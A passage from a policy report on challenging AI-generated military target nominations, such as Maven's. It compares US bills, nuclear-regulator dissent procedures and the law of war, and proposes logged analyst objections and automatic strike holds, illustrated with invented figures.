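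| Schiff's HALO Act | Partial: records of operators' actions, and optional tests of whether operators can challenge outputs | None for disputed targets; a weapon must stop if it cannot keep within its limits | None for individual targets | Yes, for reporting concerns about AI to oversight officials |
| Kelly's bill | Records of targeting decisions only | None reported | None reported | None reported |
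| Senate defence bill, sections 1647 and 1653 | Partial: records and an incident repository; the bill also requires training to question outputs | None reported; operators can intervene or terminate | None reported | None reported |
| House defence bill, sections 1502 and 1524 | Incident reporting, and a policy update that must cover auditability | None reported | None reported | None reported |

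The existing vetting procedure is stronger on logged objections than any of the bills, because a dissenting agency objects to a specific target and gives its reasons. Congress could make vetting compulsory and give the commander's own analysts a vote in a law that doesn't mention AI.

Schiff's is the only bill in the table with a clear provision on reprisal. It would require the Pentagon to update its whistleblower protections so that people who use AI for military or intelligence purposes can report concerns without fear of reprisal. The bill's exemption for non-weapon systems does not apply to this section, so the section would cover analysts who use Maven. It also calls for procedures to investigate and respond to complaints, but sets no deadline and does not link the procedures to a pending strike.

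The remaining bills do little to create a channel for analysts' objections. The Coons and Reed bill mostly concerns the certification and testing of autonomous weapons, and Slotkin's relies on prohibitions. A bill by Kelly and Senator Tom Cotton would have the Pentagon study how AI affects the skills of its personnel. This matters in the long run because analysts who lose the habit of examining raw evidence will have fewer objections to make.

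### What could become law

The defence bill is the most likely route for any of these proposals because Congress passes one every year. The Senate committee finished its version on 10 June, and the Republican majority accepted the AI provisions into the base text, according to Liang. Progress then slowed for reasons largely unrelated to AI. In July, Senate Democrats blocked the bill over the war with Iran (ABC News, *Senate Democrats block $1 trillion defense bill in protest over Iran war*, 2026). The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. It also arranged to attach a disputed voting bill to the defence bill before sending it to the Senate (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026).

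In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's text. It is unclear whether negotiators have since agreed on a compromise. Such bills typically pass in December or January, so the provisions could still change or disappear.

The two versions differ. In the Senate version, section 1647 sorts systems into two tiers by how much human judgement their risks require, and section 1653 requires regulations that keep the use of force under a clear and accountable human chain of command. A stronger chain of command improves accountability, but it does not help someone outside the chain dispute its decisions.

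Section 1524 of the House version would require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, to cover AI that is meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about force. That would plainly include Maven. The update would also have to address human responsibility, auditability, training and human intervention, but the House leaves most of the detail to the Pentagon. The new directive could therefore include a duty to answer analysts' objections, or it could make no mention of analysts.

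President Trump had already ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, in a national security memorandum signed on 5 June that also contained other measures on AI. The January 2023 version was still the latest when Liang described the order in the summer, and it is unclear how far the rewrite has progressed since. In January, before the memorandum, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had instructed that AI vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the Pentagon would reconsider earlier restraints. A revised directive therefore seems more likely to remove obstacles to using AI than to add a new way of objecting to its use.

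Even the Senate's rules would depend on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work under realistic conditions, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### Principles from outside Congress

The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and Schiff's bill would require weapons with AI to follow them. One principle is that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO's 2021 AI strategy contains a nearly identical commitment. Both are about software that malfunctions, and neither sets out what an analyst should do when the software has behaved normally and a superior has accepted a bad nomination.

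The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has argued that AI should support, not replace, human judgement in decisions about force. A protected channel would be one way to put that into practice, but a military could also claim to meet the standard by having an officer approve each target.

### "Humans will always decide"

Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans will always make the final decision roughly matches the Pentagon's position. The 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, though Liang notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. If a person already approves every target, a further procedure might seem like extra paperwork that delays attacks on real launchers.

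Critics mostly accept that a person approves the targets, but question what that person can examine. Just Security asks how much time, information and independence people need to be an effective safeguard, and doubts that someone validating hundreds of recommendations under pressure can exercise independent judgement. An officer who sees only the final output may also miss an error in the data behind it. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in a sworn declaration in June that xAI's Grok chatbot had contributed to work in Maven that helped deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the Iran war.

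On average, that is one target about every three minutes. The average somewhat overstates the problem, because many people work at once and planners may have studied a fixed target for years. Still, the Minab school was on a planned target that people had approved, so the Pentagon's assurance was true in that case but did not protect the children.

The dispute is partly about evidence that only the Pentagon has. If officers regularly reject the software's nominations and can say why, human approval probably serves some of the purpose of a channel. If they accept nearly all of them, outsiders cannot tell whether the nominations are very good or the officers have stopped checking.

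## Can a recorded objection be made to require a real answer?

A rule can require an officer to reply to an analyst's objection before a strike goes ahead, and require that the commander see both the objection and the reply. Making the officer think about the objection is harder. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, has tried for decades to ensure that staff who disagree with its decisions get both a reply and real consideration. Its experience suggests that staff can get written answers, but slowly, and that a sizeable minority think asking for one will hurt their careers.

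### What the record would contain

The table shows one possible design for a logged objection, with fictional entries for the walled compound. The design borrows from the NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process* (2019), a form on which staff give the disputed document's title and file number, their reasons, and their proposed alternatives.

| Entry | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Target identifier | Record number, coordinates and version of the folder | Ties the objection to the place, even if the record changes |
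| Ground | Wrong identification | Shows at a glance what kind of error the analyst suspects |
| Evidence | Satellite image of 19 April: the "launch tubes" lie end to end beside a pump | Gives the officer something specific to confirm or rebut |
| Confidence | About 70 per cent | Lets analysts log doubts as well as certainties |
| Time | 20 April, 09:10 | Shows who could have known what, and when |
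| What would resolve it | A new, sharper image of the yard | Turns the dispute into a task |
| Reply due | Head of target development, by 18:00 and before validation | Makes one named person responsible |

The analyst would choose the ground for the objection from a short list: wrong identification, outdated information, civilians missing from the damage estimate, a weak inference, or evidence that the analyst cannot trace. A fixed list takes seconds to use and lets staff count how often each kind of doubt comes up. The analyst would also record a confidence level, because many useful doubts fall well short of certainty. An analyst who sees a one in three chance that a family lives in the compound should log it, even though the doubt is probably mistaken.

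The entry on what would resolve the doubt is probably the most useful, because without it two people may just trade opinions about a blurry video.

Suppose the head of target development reads this objection at 10:00 and requests the new image. It arrives at 14:20 and shows pipes running from the pump to a field. The officer could still technically reply by typing "reviewed, assessment stands". To prevent that, the rule would require the officer to accept, partly accept or reject the objection, cite dated evidence for that choice, and respond to the analyst's evidence.

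The officer accepts the objection in part, writing that the tubes are irrigation pipe but that a drone filmed a launcher entering the compound on 18 April and nobody has seen it leave. The analyst adds that the compound has a second gate, which the drone could not see. At validation, the senior officer reads the exchange in a few lines. That officer may still approve the compound as a target, and may be right to, but everyone involved knows that the case for the strike now depends on one truck and an unwatched gate.

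An objection has to be recorded on the target's own file, unlike the 2019 note about the Minab school, which was in an unconnected tool. Even there, planners and commanders could miss it, because they mostly work from summaries. The software would have to copy an open objection into every brief and ranked list that includes the target. If someone entered the same building again under a new number, the software would have to match the two entries by location.

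Closed objections should also stay on the file, because the reason for rejecting one may stop being true. An officer may be right to reject an analyst's doubt about a target in April because a launcher is there, but that answer would no longer hold in June if the launcher had moved.

### What an analyst has to be able to see

An analyst can do little with a score of 0.91 and a red box on a map. Research on contestable AI, meaning systems whose output people can challenge, gives some idea of what else the screen should show. Most of it concerns members of the public appealing against decisions about themselves, such as a refused loan. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics principles. The submitters disagreed about what contestability is, but agreed that it should protect individuals.

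A family living in a nominated compound cannot appeal, because nobody will tell them about the nomination. The analyst has to contest it without hearing from them, so the closest research is on expert users. Lyons and colleagues describe a system that Hirsch and colleagues built to evaluate how psychotherapists conduct their sessions. Its designers saw a risk that people would use its output "as a blunt assessment tool". They recommended explanations, confidence scores, a way to trace each output, user training and continued monitoring.

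For the compound, that might mean showing the analyst the video frames in which the model detected launch tubes, the date of every source, and the model's other candidate labels. The analyst should also see which entries the software copied from older records. Otherwise one old mistake can appear in three places and look like three sources.

*Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) draws on a distinction between explaining an output, which means describing how the system produced it, and justifying it, which requires reasons from outside the system. Highlighting the tubes in the video explains the detection, but justifying the nomination requires outside evidence, such as the film of the launcher at the gate. An analyst who saw only explanations could confirm that the software had worked as designed even though the record it used was wrong.

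Alfrink and colleagues also describe parking enforcement in Amsterdam, which is a good model. Cars with cameras scan number plates and check them against a national register. If a driver has not paid within five minutes, an inspector examines four photographs for an innocent reason, such as unloading, and checks that the software read the plate correctly. An inspector who is unsure sends a colleague to check in person. Fined drivers can see the photographs online and have six weeks to appeal.

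Someone disputing a target should have at least what the parking inspector has, which is the original images and a way to request another look. In a war, that will usually have to come from a drone or a satellite, which may be in use elsewhere.

Developers might not build any of this unless the customer asks for it. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at Australia's national science agency. Contestability came up in eight of the interviews, while reliability and safety came up in 19.

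### How the nuclear regulator answers dissenters

Before the NRC issues a document, the staff responsible for it record that they concur. An employee who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the draft can refuse to concur. Under NRC (2020), the agency's directive on non-concurrence, that employee must normally try an informal discussion first. If it fails, the employee submits a non-concurrence form, usually within five business days of giving notice. The supervisor reads the form, may add comments and signs it.

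A senior manager, normally the one above whoever will sign the document, then takes charge of the response and appoints a coordinator. The coordinator writes a summary of the dispute and gets the employee's agreement to it. This step is worth copying because it makes it harder for the agency to substitute an easier question for the one the employee raised. If the employee has requested a written evaluation, the coordinator must write one that an independent reader could follow, including reasons if the agency changes nothing.

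The package goes back to everyone on the concurrence list, and people who had already agreed may withdraw their agreement. The signer normally waits until the senior manager has signed off on the response. In the rare case that cannot wait, the signer must first coordinate with the director of the enforcement office.

A targeting channel should improve on some of the NRC's rules. An NRC employee who does not tick the box for a written evaluation has no right to one. If the employee later agrees, the agency keeps the form, but the document itself shows no sign of the objection. Staff can also ask to have their names taken off the concurrence list. This does not start the procedure, although the supervisor must tell the signer about the disagreement. For targets, the written reply should be automatic, and a dissenting analyst's name should not simply disappear from the folder.

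The second procedure, the Differing Professional Opinion, is for contesting positions the agency has already adopted. The targeting equivalent would be an objection to a compound that is already on the target list. NRC (2023), the directive for this procedure, requires the employee to describe the existing position, the differing view and the consequences if the agency keeps its position. The employee also rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low.

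A panel, normally of three people, investigates and reports to a senior official. The official can reject the panel's advice but must give the employee a decision with reasons, and the employee can appeal. The panel is not supposed to consider the employee's motives or qualifications. That rule would be useful in a headquarters where the analyst may be a sergeant and the officer who replies may be a colonel.

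The NRC aimed to finish these cases in 135 business days, about six months, with another 77 for an appeal. Non-concurrences had no fixed limit and historically took 59 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). In October 2025, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank, urged the agency to handle differing opinions faster and keep matching its responses to each issue's safety significance. Congress had already called for something similar.

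In March 2026 the NRC set new targets of 11 to 15 business days for non-concurrences and 11 to 21 for differing opinions. Two pilot cases averaged 7.5 business days. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that reviews would be just as thorough, but two cases are too few to show that.

The agency saved the time by having staff work only on disputes until they finish, instead of handling them on top of their normal work. This suggests that much of the 59 days was spent waiting. An objection to a target would similarly need someone on shift whose job is to answer it.

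The NRC will also stop reviewing issues it has already addressed. That is reasonable for an engineering question, but riskier for a compound, where people and vehicles come and go.

Few staff use either procedure. The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year, and about ten or fewer lead to a formal dispute. NRC (2014) counted 28 differing opinions since 2004, of which 24 had led to a decision and one had been withdrawn by its author.

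There appears to be no public tally of how often an objection changed the outcome. The NRC could produce one, since its form has boxes for whether the employee finally agreed, agreed with some of the changes or still disagreed. In one published case, *Non-Concurrence Process* (NRC, 2025), the employee still disagreed at the end.

Objections at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission do at least reach the commissioners. In a paper to them on reactor inspections, staff disclosed that they had considered a non-concurrence, a formal staff objection, about a screening process.

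### What the staff thought

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* judged the procedure a valuable tool that generally worked as intended. It recommended clearer expectations about timing and a way for objectors to track their cases. The auditors also investigated claims that managers had punished people for objecting. In several instances, an employee's performance rating had dropped right after filing, but the auditors could not show that filing caused the drop.

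That finding appears in the NRC's internal study of reprisal, which the agency released in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). In a 1994 survey cited there, 40 per cent of respondents thought the climate for using the differing-opinion procedure was unfavourable, and staff described filing as "suicidal to your career". The share of staff who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45 per cent in 1998 to 77 per cent in 2015, though it barely changed between 2009 and 2015.

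In 2015, about 62 per cent of staff said they would use the procedures, and about 15 per cent said they would not. Most of those who would not, roughly one in eight of all staff, feared negative consequences. About a third thought the procedures harmed careers, and about half did not know.

People who had filed objections were gloomier. In a survey reported in Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), three quarters of them said they had received poor performance reviews after objecting, and 63 per cent felt excluded from work. Only 32 per cent thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. Few people file, so these percentages may represent a handful of individuals, and those who lost an argument may be more inclined to blame later problems on it.

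The reprisal study concluded that the data did not prove a chilled work environment, where staff widely feel unable to raise concerns. Lochbaum (2018) disagreed in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. He notes that Renee Pedersen, who wrote the study, had managed both procedures for years. The study argues that perception matters as much as reality here. That seems right for a targeting channel, because an analyst who wrongly expects punishment will still keep quiet about the irrigation pipe.

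### Diplomats and intelligence analysts

The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that staff could send objections to policy to senior officials without their superiors' approval. Under the department's Foreign Affairs Manual, the Policy Planning Staff acknowledges a message within two working days and normally sends a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days.

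On 13 July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse quickly. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later said he had read the message and responded. Kabul fell on 15 August, before even the shorter deadline for a reply had passed.

The State Department normally keeps dissent messages internal, which makes it hard to count them or measure their effect. The ones that became public suggest that an answer is easier to get than a change of policy. In 2016, 51 officials called for military strikes against the Syrian government, and the Obama administration did not order them. The next year, about 1,000 staff signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban. The White House press secretary responded publicly that they could "get with the program or they can go".

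Intelligence analysts have both written standards and someone to complain to. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires them to describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. These requirements would suit an objection record well, and they could also apply to the officer's reply.

The 2004 law that reorganised American intelligence also required an official, known as the analytic ombudsman, to hear analysts' concerns about bias or political pressure. The ombudsman can counsel, mediate, recommend changes and begin inquiries. These powers are useful for a persistent problem in an office but poorly suited to a dispute over one target. For example, the ombudsman Barry Zulauf did not report on the handling of intelligence about foreign interference in the 2020 election until January 2021, after the election was over.

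In 2015, analysts at Central Command complained that their superiors were making reports on the war against Islamic State too optimistic. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in early 2017 that the evidence did not support the most serious charge, deliberate falsification. That finding came well over a year after the complaints, too late to help anyone who relied on the reports in 2015, whether or not the analysts were right.

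### Empty replies, missing records and cover for the institution

Officers who have to answer many objections will probably start pasting in the same answer. Requiring a reason helps a little. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, notes that the US Food and Drug Administration requires a memo from officials who reject a recommendation on a differing opinion. But officials can write empty memos too, and software can now draft a specific-sounding one in seconds.

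The reply would be better if it named a check that someone else can verify, such as a review of the image that arrived at 14:20. Auditors could then read a random sample of replies and see whether the checks happened. They could also easily find identical wording in replies about 50 different targets.

More troubling, people may avoid creating the record. A logged objection is a specific warning that could matter in a later prosecution, so a commander may prefer to hear doubts informally, and analysts may learn that they are expected to telephone first. The NRC's rules leave room for this. They normally require informal discussion before a formal objection, and for differing opinions they don't require written records of those discussions. Banning informal discussion would be foolish, because it resolves many disputes with little effort. In targeting, though, the analyst could log the doubt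 before discussing it, using software that timestamps the entry and prevents its deletion.

Legal risk also gives commanders a reason to answer objections on the record. A commander who ordered a new image and gave a dated reason for rejecting an objection has a better defence than one who has no record of a response. This will reassure careful commanders more than careless ones, and it will not stop anyone from handling an objection by telephone to keep it off the record.

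The last complaint is that a log mainly protects the institution, which can cite it after a disaster as proof that it listens. Harrison's review partly supports this. Staff who had filed objections worried mostly about whether the procedures worked, while the managers who ruled on the objections worried mostly about how long the procedures took. Interviewees broadly agreed that the NRC should keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. That is a respectable reason for an employer, but a hearing that never changed a decision would not help the people in the compound.

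Even if the log changed no decisions at first, investigators could use it to trace errors. After a bad strike, they could see who doubted the target, on what evidence, and who answered. The log would also show patterns that no single dispute reveals. For example, a dozen analysts in different places might object that the model has mistaken pipes for launch tubes, which would give the developers a specific problem to fix.

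The military could also use the log to check whether analysts' objections tend to be right. Suppose a force strikes 1,000 targets, including 40 to which analysts had objected. Later assessments find that 8 of those 40 targets were wrong, or 20 per cent, compared with 19 of the other 960, or about 2 per cent. Commanders would have strong grounds to take objections more seriously. If the two rates were about the same, the objections would be adding little except delay. The comparison leaves out strikes that an objection prevented, and it depends on someone assessing the disputed targets properly afterwards.

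## Should a disputed nomination stop automatically?

An officer's duty to answer an objection is of little use if the strike goes ahead before the officer has answered. An automatic hold would keep the nomination from advancing until then. For a fixed target that planners have developed in advance, a hold usually does little harm and seems well worth having. For a launcher that could drive away within minutes, a hold may do more harm than it prevents, unless somebody can keep the launcher in sight while others review the objection.

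No bill in Congress is known to contain a model for putting a disputed nomination on hold, but parts of one exist in the law of war, lists of protected places, and stop rules outside the military, such as a factory worker's power to halt an assembly line or the pause before a surgeon's first incision. Adapting them to targeting would require several choices.

### What a hold has to settle

A nomination could stop automatically after any objection, or only after one that names an error and cites evidence for it. Requiring evidence seems better. An analyst with an image of irrigation pipes beside a pump could then stop the nomination of a walled compound, while one who felt only a vague unease could log it without stopping the nomination. Software could also trigger a hold by itself, for example when the newest image of a site is older than the command allows.

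The hold should last about as long as the pending check takes. A drone already overhead can provide a second look in minutes, but a new satellite image may take a day. A hold with no time limit gives civilians the most protection, but it could leave a real launcher store standing for a month because a busy officer never opened the file.

Any time limit needs a default for when nobody responds. Officers can defeat any objection by waiting if the nomination then goes ahead, but an understaffed office will lose sound targets if it is cancelled. A compromise would be to send the nomination back to the folder stage when time runs out. This keeps the work already done, but anyone who still wants the target has to resubmit it with the objection attached.

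The law gives some support for not treating a lack of reply as permission to attack. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, describes an aircrew sent to bomb a supposed command centre that turns out to display a protective emblem, such as a red cross. The crew must suspend the attack, report what they have seen and ask for confirmation. If nobody confirms that the target is military, the attack stays suspended. An emblem is stronger evidence than most analysts will have, but the same default would make sense when an analyst contests a nomination with a dated photograph.

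Someone also has to be able to lift the hold. If that person is the officer who nominated the target, the hold is little more than a reminder. A more senior officer would be a better choice, but would take longer. Whoever lifts it should have to give a written reason that cites evidence newer than the objection. For the compound, that evidence could be the image that arrived at 14:20.

### Which nominations to hold

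A military could apply the hold to every dispute or only to some. The table compares four designs.

| Design | What it stops | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | Any disputed nomination, until someone resolves the dispute | Nobody can wait out the objection | Fleeting targets escape |
| Timed hold | Any disputed nomination, for a set period | Commanders can plan around it | Time may run out before the check is finished |
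| Limited hold | Disputed nominations of planned targets, or of places where civilians are likely | Delays the strikes that can best wait, or that could do most harm | Depends on someone classifying the target correctly |
| Class-wide hold | Every nomination that relies on the same suspect data or model | One objection can stop many copies of an error | Delays many sound targets as well |

A hold limited to places where civilians are likely would have to rely on what the analyst says is there, not on what the record says. The Minab school was recorded as part of a naval base, so a rule based on the record would have left it out. A hold limited to planned targets would be easier to apply, but staff could avoid it by relabelling a building as a fleeting target. Basing the hold on whether the target can move would be safer than basing it on which procedure staff are using.

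A class-wide hold is appropriate when the fault is in the data or the model. Suppose the software misidentified irrigation pipes as launch tubes at the compound, and 60 other nominations in farming districts rely on the same kind of detection. Analysts elsewhere may not know about the mistake. A class-wide hold would stop all 60 until someone found other evidence for each.

Old data could trigger the same kind of hold. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the researcher Marta Bo says that AI targeting platforms have functions that flag old data and prompt users to verify it, for instance against newer satellite images. If the Minab strike relied on such a platform and old data, she argues, the failure to configure the platform properly would itself violate the duty to take precautions. Maven reportedly did not flag the old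 intelligence on Minab, so these functions may be less common than Bo suggests, or may not work as users expect.

Commanders would have a strong incentive to lift a class-wide hold, since it could delay hundreds of sound targets. Before Minab, commanders bypassed database warnings that covered much of the Iranian target list. The software could release each record only after someone had updated it, so that no one could release an entire list with one signature.

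### What Article 57 requires

The main legal text is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. It also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

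An analyst's objection often will not make an error apparent, so it will not always trigger the duty to suspend. The duty to verify has a much lower threshold. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that any doubt beyond speculation triggers it. While doubt remains, attackers must keep checking by whatever feasible means they have, even if the evidence already justifies treating the target as military. On this reading, an objection that cites a dated image creates a legal duty to look again, and a hold gives staff time to do so.

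The duty to suspend also applies to the people carrying out the attack. Quéguiner gives the example of a tank driver who has orders to destroy a bridge and sees fleeing civilians sheltering under it. The driver cannot assume that the planners took the civilians into account, and must at least pause to let them leave or ask for the order to be confirmed. An analyst watching live video is in a similar position, but usually controls no weapon and depends on someone else to pause.

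The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Kumar (2026) notes in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that the duties to take constant care, verify targets and take feasible precautions are also customary law, which binds even states outside the treaty. Schmitt and Schauss say the same of Article 57's precautions in general, although the Pentagon disputes one of them, the duty to choose whichever of several equivalent targets endangers civilians least. A state that has not joined the treaty would therefore struggle to argue that it need not verify its targets.

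American policy has also moved in this direction. The December 2016 edition of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied any legal presumption of civilian status. According to Defence Connect's *Presumed civilian status added to US Law of War*, the 2023 revision tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. If an analyst's image refutes the only evidence that the compound holds launchers, commanders should again presume it is civilian.

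The word "feasible" limits these requirements. A 1980 weapons treaty defines feasible precautions as those practically possible in the circumstances, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations. Several states, including Britain and France, adopted the same definition for Additional Protocol I. The Pentagon's manual lists what a commander may consider: the effect on the mission, the risk to the commander's own forces, the likely benefit to civilians, the time and resources required, and whether the precaution rules out other options.

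Article 57 therefore does not require an automatic hold. A commander who reads the objection, has no drone available and faces an urgent threat might lawfully attack without checking the target again. But a military can set stricter rules for itself. The United States did so in 2013 with the "near certainty" rule for counterterrorism strikes, which it later loosened in Somalia.

### No-strike and restricted-target lists

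Militaries already use no-strike and restricted target lists to limit attacks on some places before anyone objects. A restriction might allow an attack only at night or only with a small bomb.

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015), staff add a place to the American no-strike list by identifying and describing it, nominating it, verifying the entry and coordinating its approval, then distributing the list. A separate procedure for changing a place's status might apply if enemy troops began firing from a hospital, since military use can make a protected place a lawful target.

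A place may also be on such a list for political reasons. Germany made this point in a reservation to *AJP-3.9* (2016), NATO's targeting doctrine, so that nobody would assume every attack on a listed place is illegal. The decision to remove an entry can therefore depend on policy as well as evidence, and the person making it needs to know why the place was listed.

No-strike lists only work if the right places are on them and someone checks them. Kumar asks whether the Minab school was on a no-strike list, and if it was, why nobody consulted the list before the strike. Software could at least compare the coordinates of every nomination with the list.

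The restricted list is a good model for a hold because its entries already include the names, reasons and time limits that a hold would need. An objection to the compound could create a temporary entry that bars an attack until there is a new image of the yard. The entry would run from 20 April to 21 April, and the validating officer could lift it. If the analyst thinks the building is a school, the objection should also start a nomination to the no-strike list. Otherwise the hold would end when the command dropped the target, and someone could nominate the same building again a month later.

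### An invented example with 1,000 nominations

The usefulness of a hold depends on how often the objections are right. Suppose, for illustration, that software and staff produce 1,000 nominations, 2 per cent of which are wrong, and that analysts object to 60 per cent of the wrong nominations and 3 per cent of the sound ones.

| | Wrong | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst objects | 12 | about 29 | about 41 |
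| Nobody objects | 8 | about 951 | about 959 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

An objection raises the chance that a nomination is wrong from 2 per cent to 29 per cent, and if nobody objects, the chance falls to about 0.8 per cent. But because only 12 of the 41 objections (29 per cent) are right, an officer who saw seven out of ten fail might well conclude that the analysts were wasting everyone's time.

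Holding every disputed nomination would delay about 4 per cent of all nominations and give staff a chance to catch 12 of the 20 errors. The other 8 would go unnoticed, some of them probably because people and software made the same mistake. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl gives the example of a system that looks for threats in how people walk and misjudges a civilian with a disability. Users who already expect that result are unlikely to notice the mistake.

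The figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If only 0.5 per cent of nominations were wrong, about 9 per cent of the same analysts' objections would be right. If 2 per cent were wrong but the analysts objected to 10 per cent of the sound nominations, about 11 per cent of their objections would be right. A military would need its own records to know which case applied.

### When waiting is worth the cost

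Let *p* be the chance that a disputed nomination is wrong, *H* the harm of attacking if it is wrong, and *C* the expected cost of delay. Attacking immediately causes an expected harm of *p* × *H*. Waiting costs *C* but avoids that harm, assuming the check finds the error. It is therefore better to hold when:

*p* × *H* > *C*

If the check would find only half of the errors, the left side should be halved.

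With *p* at 29 per cent, holding a disputed nomination is worthwhile if a mistaken strike would be more than about three and a half times as bad as the delay. For an undisputed nomination, it would have to be about 120 times as bad. This difference is the argument for holding disputed nominations and letting the rest go through.

The loss from delay depends on how valuable the target is and how likely it is to escape. There is a loss only if the target is genuine, as 71 per cent of the disputed nominations in the example are. The next table uses invented points to compare the walled compound with a truck that may be carrying a launcher.

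| | Walled compound | Truck on an open road | Same truck, followed by a drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if the nomination is wrong | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected harm of attacking now | 29 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Value if the target is genuine | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that waiting loses the target | 2% | 60% | 5% |
| Expected cost of waiting | 0.7 | 21 | 1.8 |
| Hold? | Yes | No | Yes |

The strike on the compound should wait because the compound will almost certainly still be there tomorrow, and families may live in it. The truck on the open road will probably be gone by then, but if a drone can follow it, waiting carries little risk of losing it. A spare drone may therefore protect civilians better than a stricter rule would. If the truck stopped in a crowded market and the possible harm rose to 100 points, a hold would make sense even without the drone.

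For the truck on the open road, a hold would be worthwhile only if the nomination was more than 75 per cent likely to be wrong. At that level of doubt, an attack would almost certainly be unlawful. Under the British military manual, for example, commanders should treat people as civilians when there is substantial doubt about their status. Even without a hold, the commander still has to decide whether the evidence justifies an attack, and may have to let the truck go.

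The 29 per cent figure may also be too low for fleeting targets, which are the hardest to check and probably where mistakes are most common. Quéguiner cites a Human Rights Watch report on the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which found that estimates of civilian harm worked fairly well for planned targets but poorly for targets that appeared suddenly.

Schmitt and Schauss propose a similar calculation for whether an attack is lawful when the target is in doubt. They compare the value of the desired effect, multiplied by its probability, with the unintended harm, multiplied by its probability. In the example, a strike on the compound would pass that test if it was sure to destroy the compound, because 71 per cent of 50 is 35.5, which is more than 29. Even if the strike was lawful on this balance of risks, waiting would be much better, because it would lose less than one point.

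Their test for feasibility is closer to the hold rule. A precaution is infeasible when the expected military loss from taking it is excessive compared with the risk to civilians. Taken literally, this means a commander might have to wait even if the loss from the delay were slightly greater than the harm it was likely to prevent. For the truck on the open road, the loss from waiting is about seven times that harm, which would probably be excessive.

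People will disagree about the values. Schmitt and Schauss discuss the legal scholar Adil Haque's argument that mistakenly killing an innocent person is morally worse than sparing a dangerous one who may go on to kill. Anyone who agrees would give more weight to *H* and hold more targets. Schmitt and Schauss prefer to balance military and humanitarian considerations without this extra weight.

Such numbers could also do harm if staff entered them for every target. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) warns that a fixed number such as the non-combatant casualty cutoff value can replace judgement about the particular attack. Officers may approve a strike without asking a higher level if the expected number of civilian deaths is below that value. It would be safer to use the hold rule to set policy beforehand, for example that strikes on disputed buildings wait for a new image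 and strikes on disputed vehicles wait while a drone can follow them.

### Lost targets and danger to troops

Even a well-designed hold would let some genuine targets escape. If 10 of the 29 genuine but disputed targets in the example were launchers on the move, and each had a 60 per cent chance of getting away, about 6 would survive to fire later, and their victims could be civilians too.

Pausing is sometimes practical even for moving targets, though. On 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft attacked what planners thought was a Yugoslav military convoy. The planners then began to have doubts, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large groups. According to Quéguiner, they suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower, steadier aircraft to look. Its crew reported civilian vehicles among the military ones, and NATO cancelled all further attacks. People hit in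 the first attacks might have been saved if the planners had had similar doubts earlier and a rule had required a second look.

Delay also has benefits that a count of lost targets leaves out. If a suspected launcher is really a farm store, holding fire saves a missile for a real launcher, and a crew waiting for an answer can often attack another target on the list. *Law as “Friction”* (Schmitt and Jensen, 2026) argues more broadly that people misjudge the effects of legal compliance in war when they treat it merely as a constraint.

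The danger to friendly troops is a more serious problem. If a launcher is about to fire on a base, soldiers may die while an officer looks for a photograph. The British manual says that the rule on doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. Some writers go further and argue that attackers need not accept any additional risk to spare civilians. Schmitt and Schauss call that an extreme position. They think commanders should weigh the severity and likelihood of the danger against the risk to civilians.

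A hold could include an emergency exception for an imminent attack on friendly forces, with a written reason due within an hour. Commanders might overuse the exception, so auditors would need to count how often they did. It would be hard to justify for most planned strikes on buildings, but plausible for a strike on a truck with its launcher raised.

### Obstruction and habit

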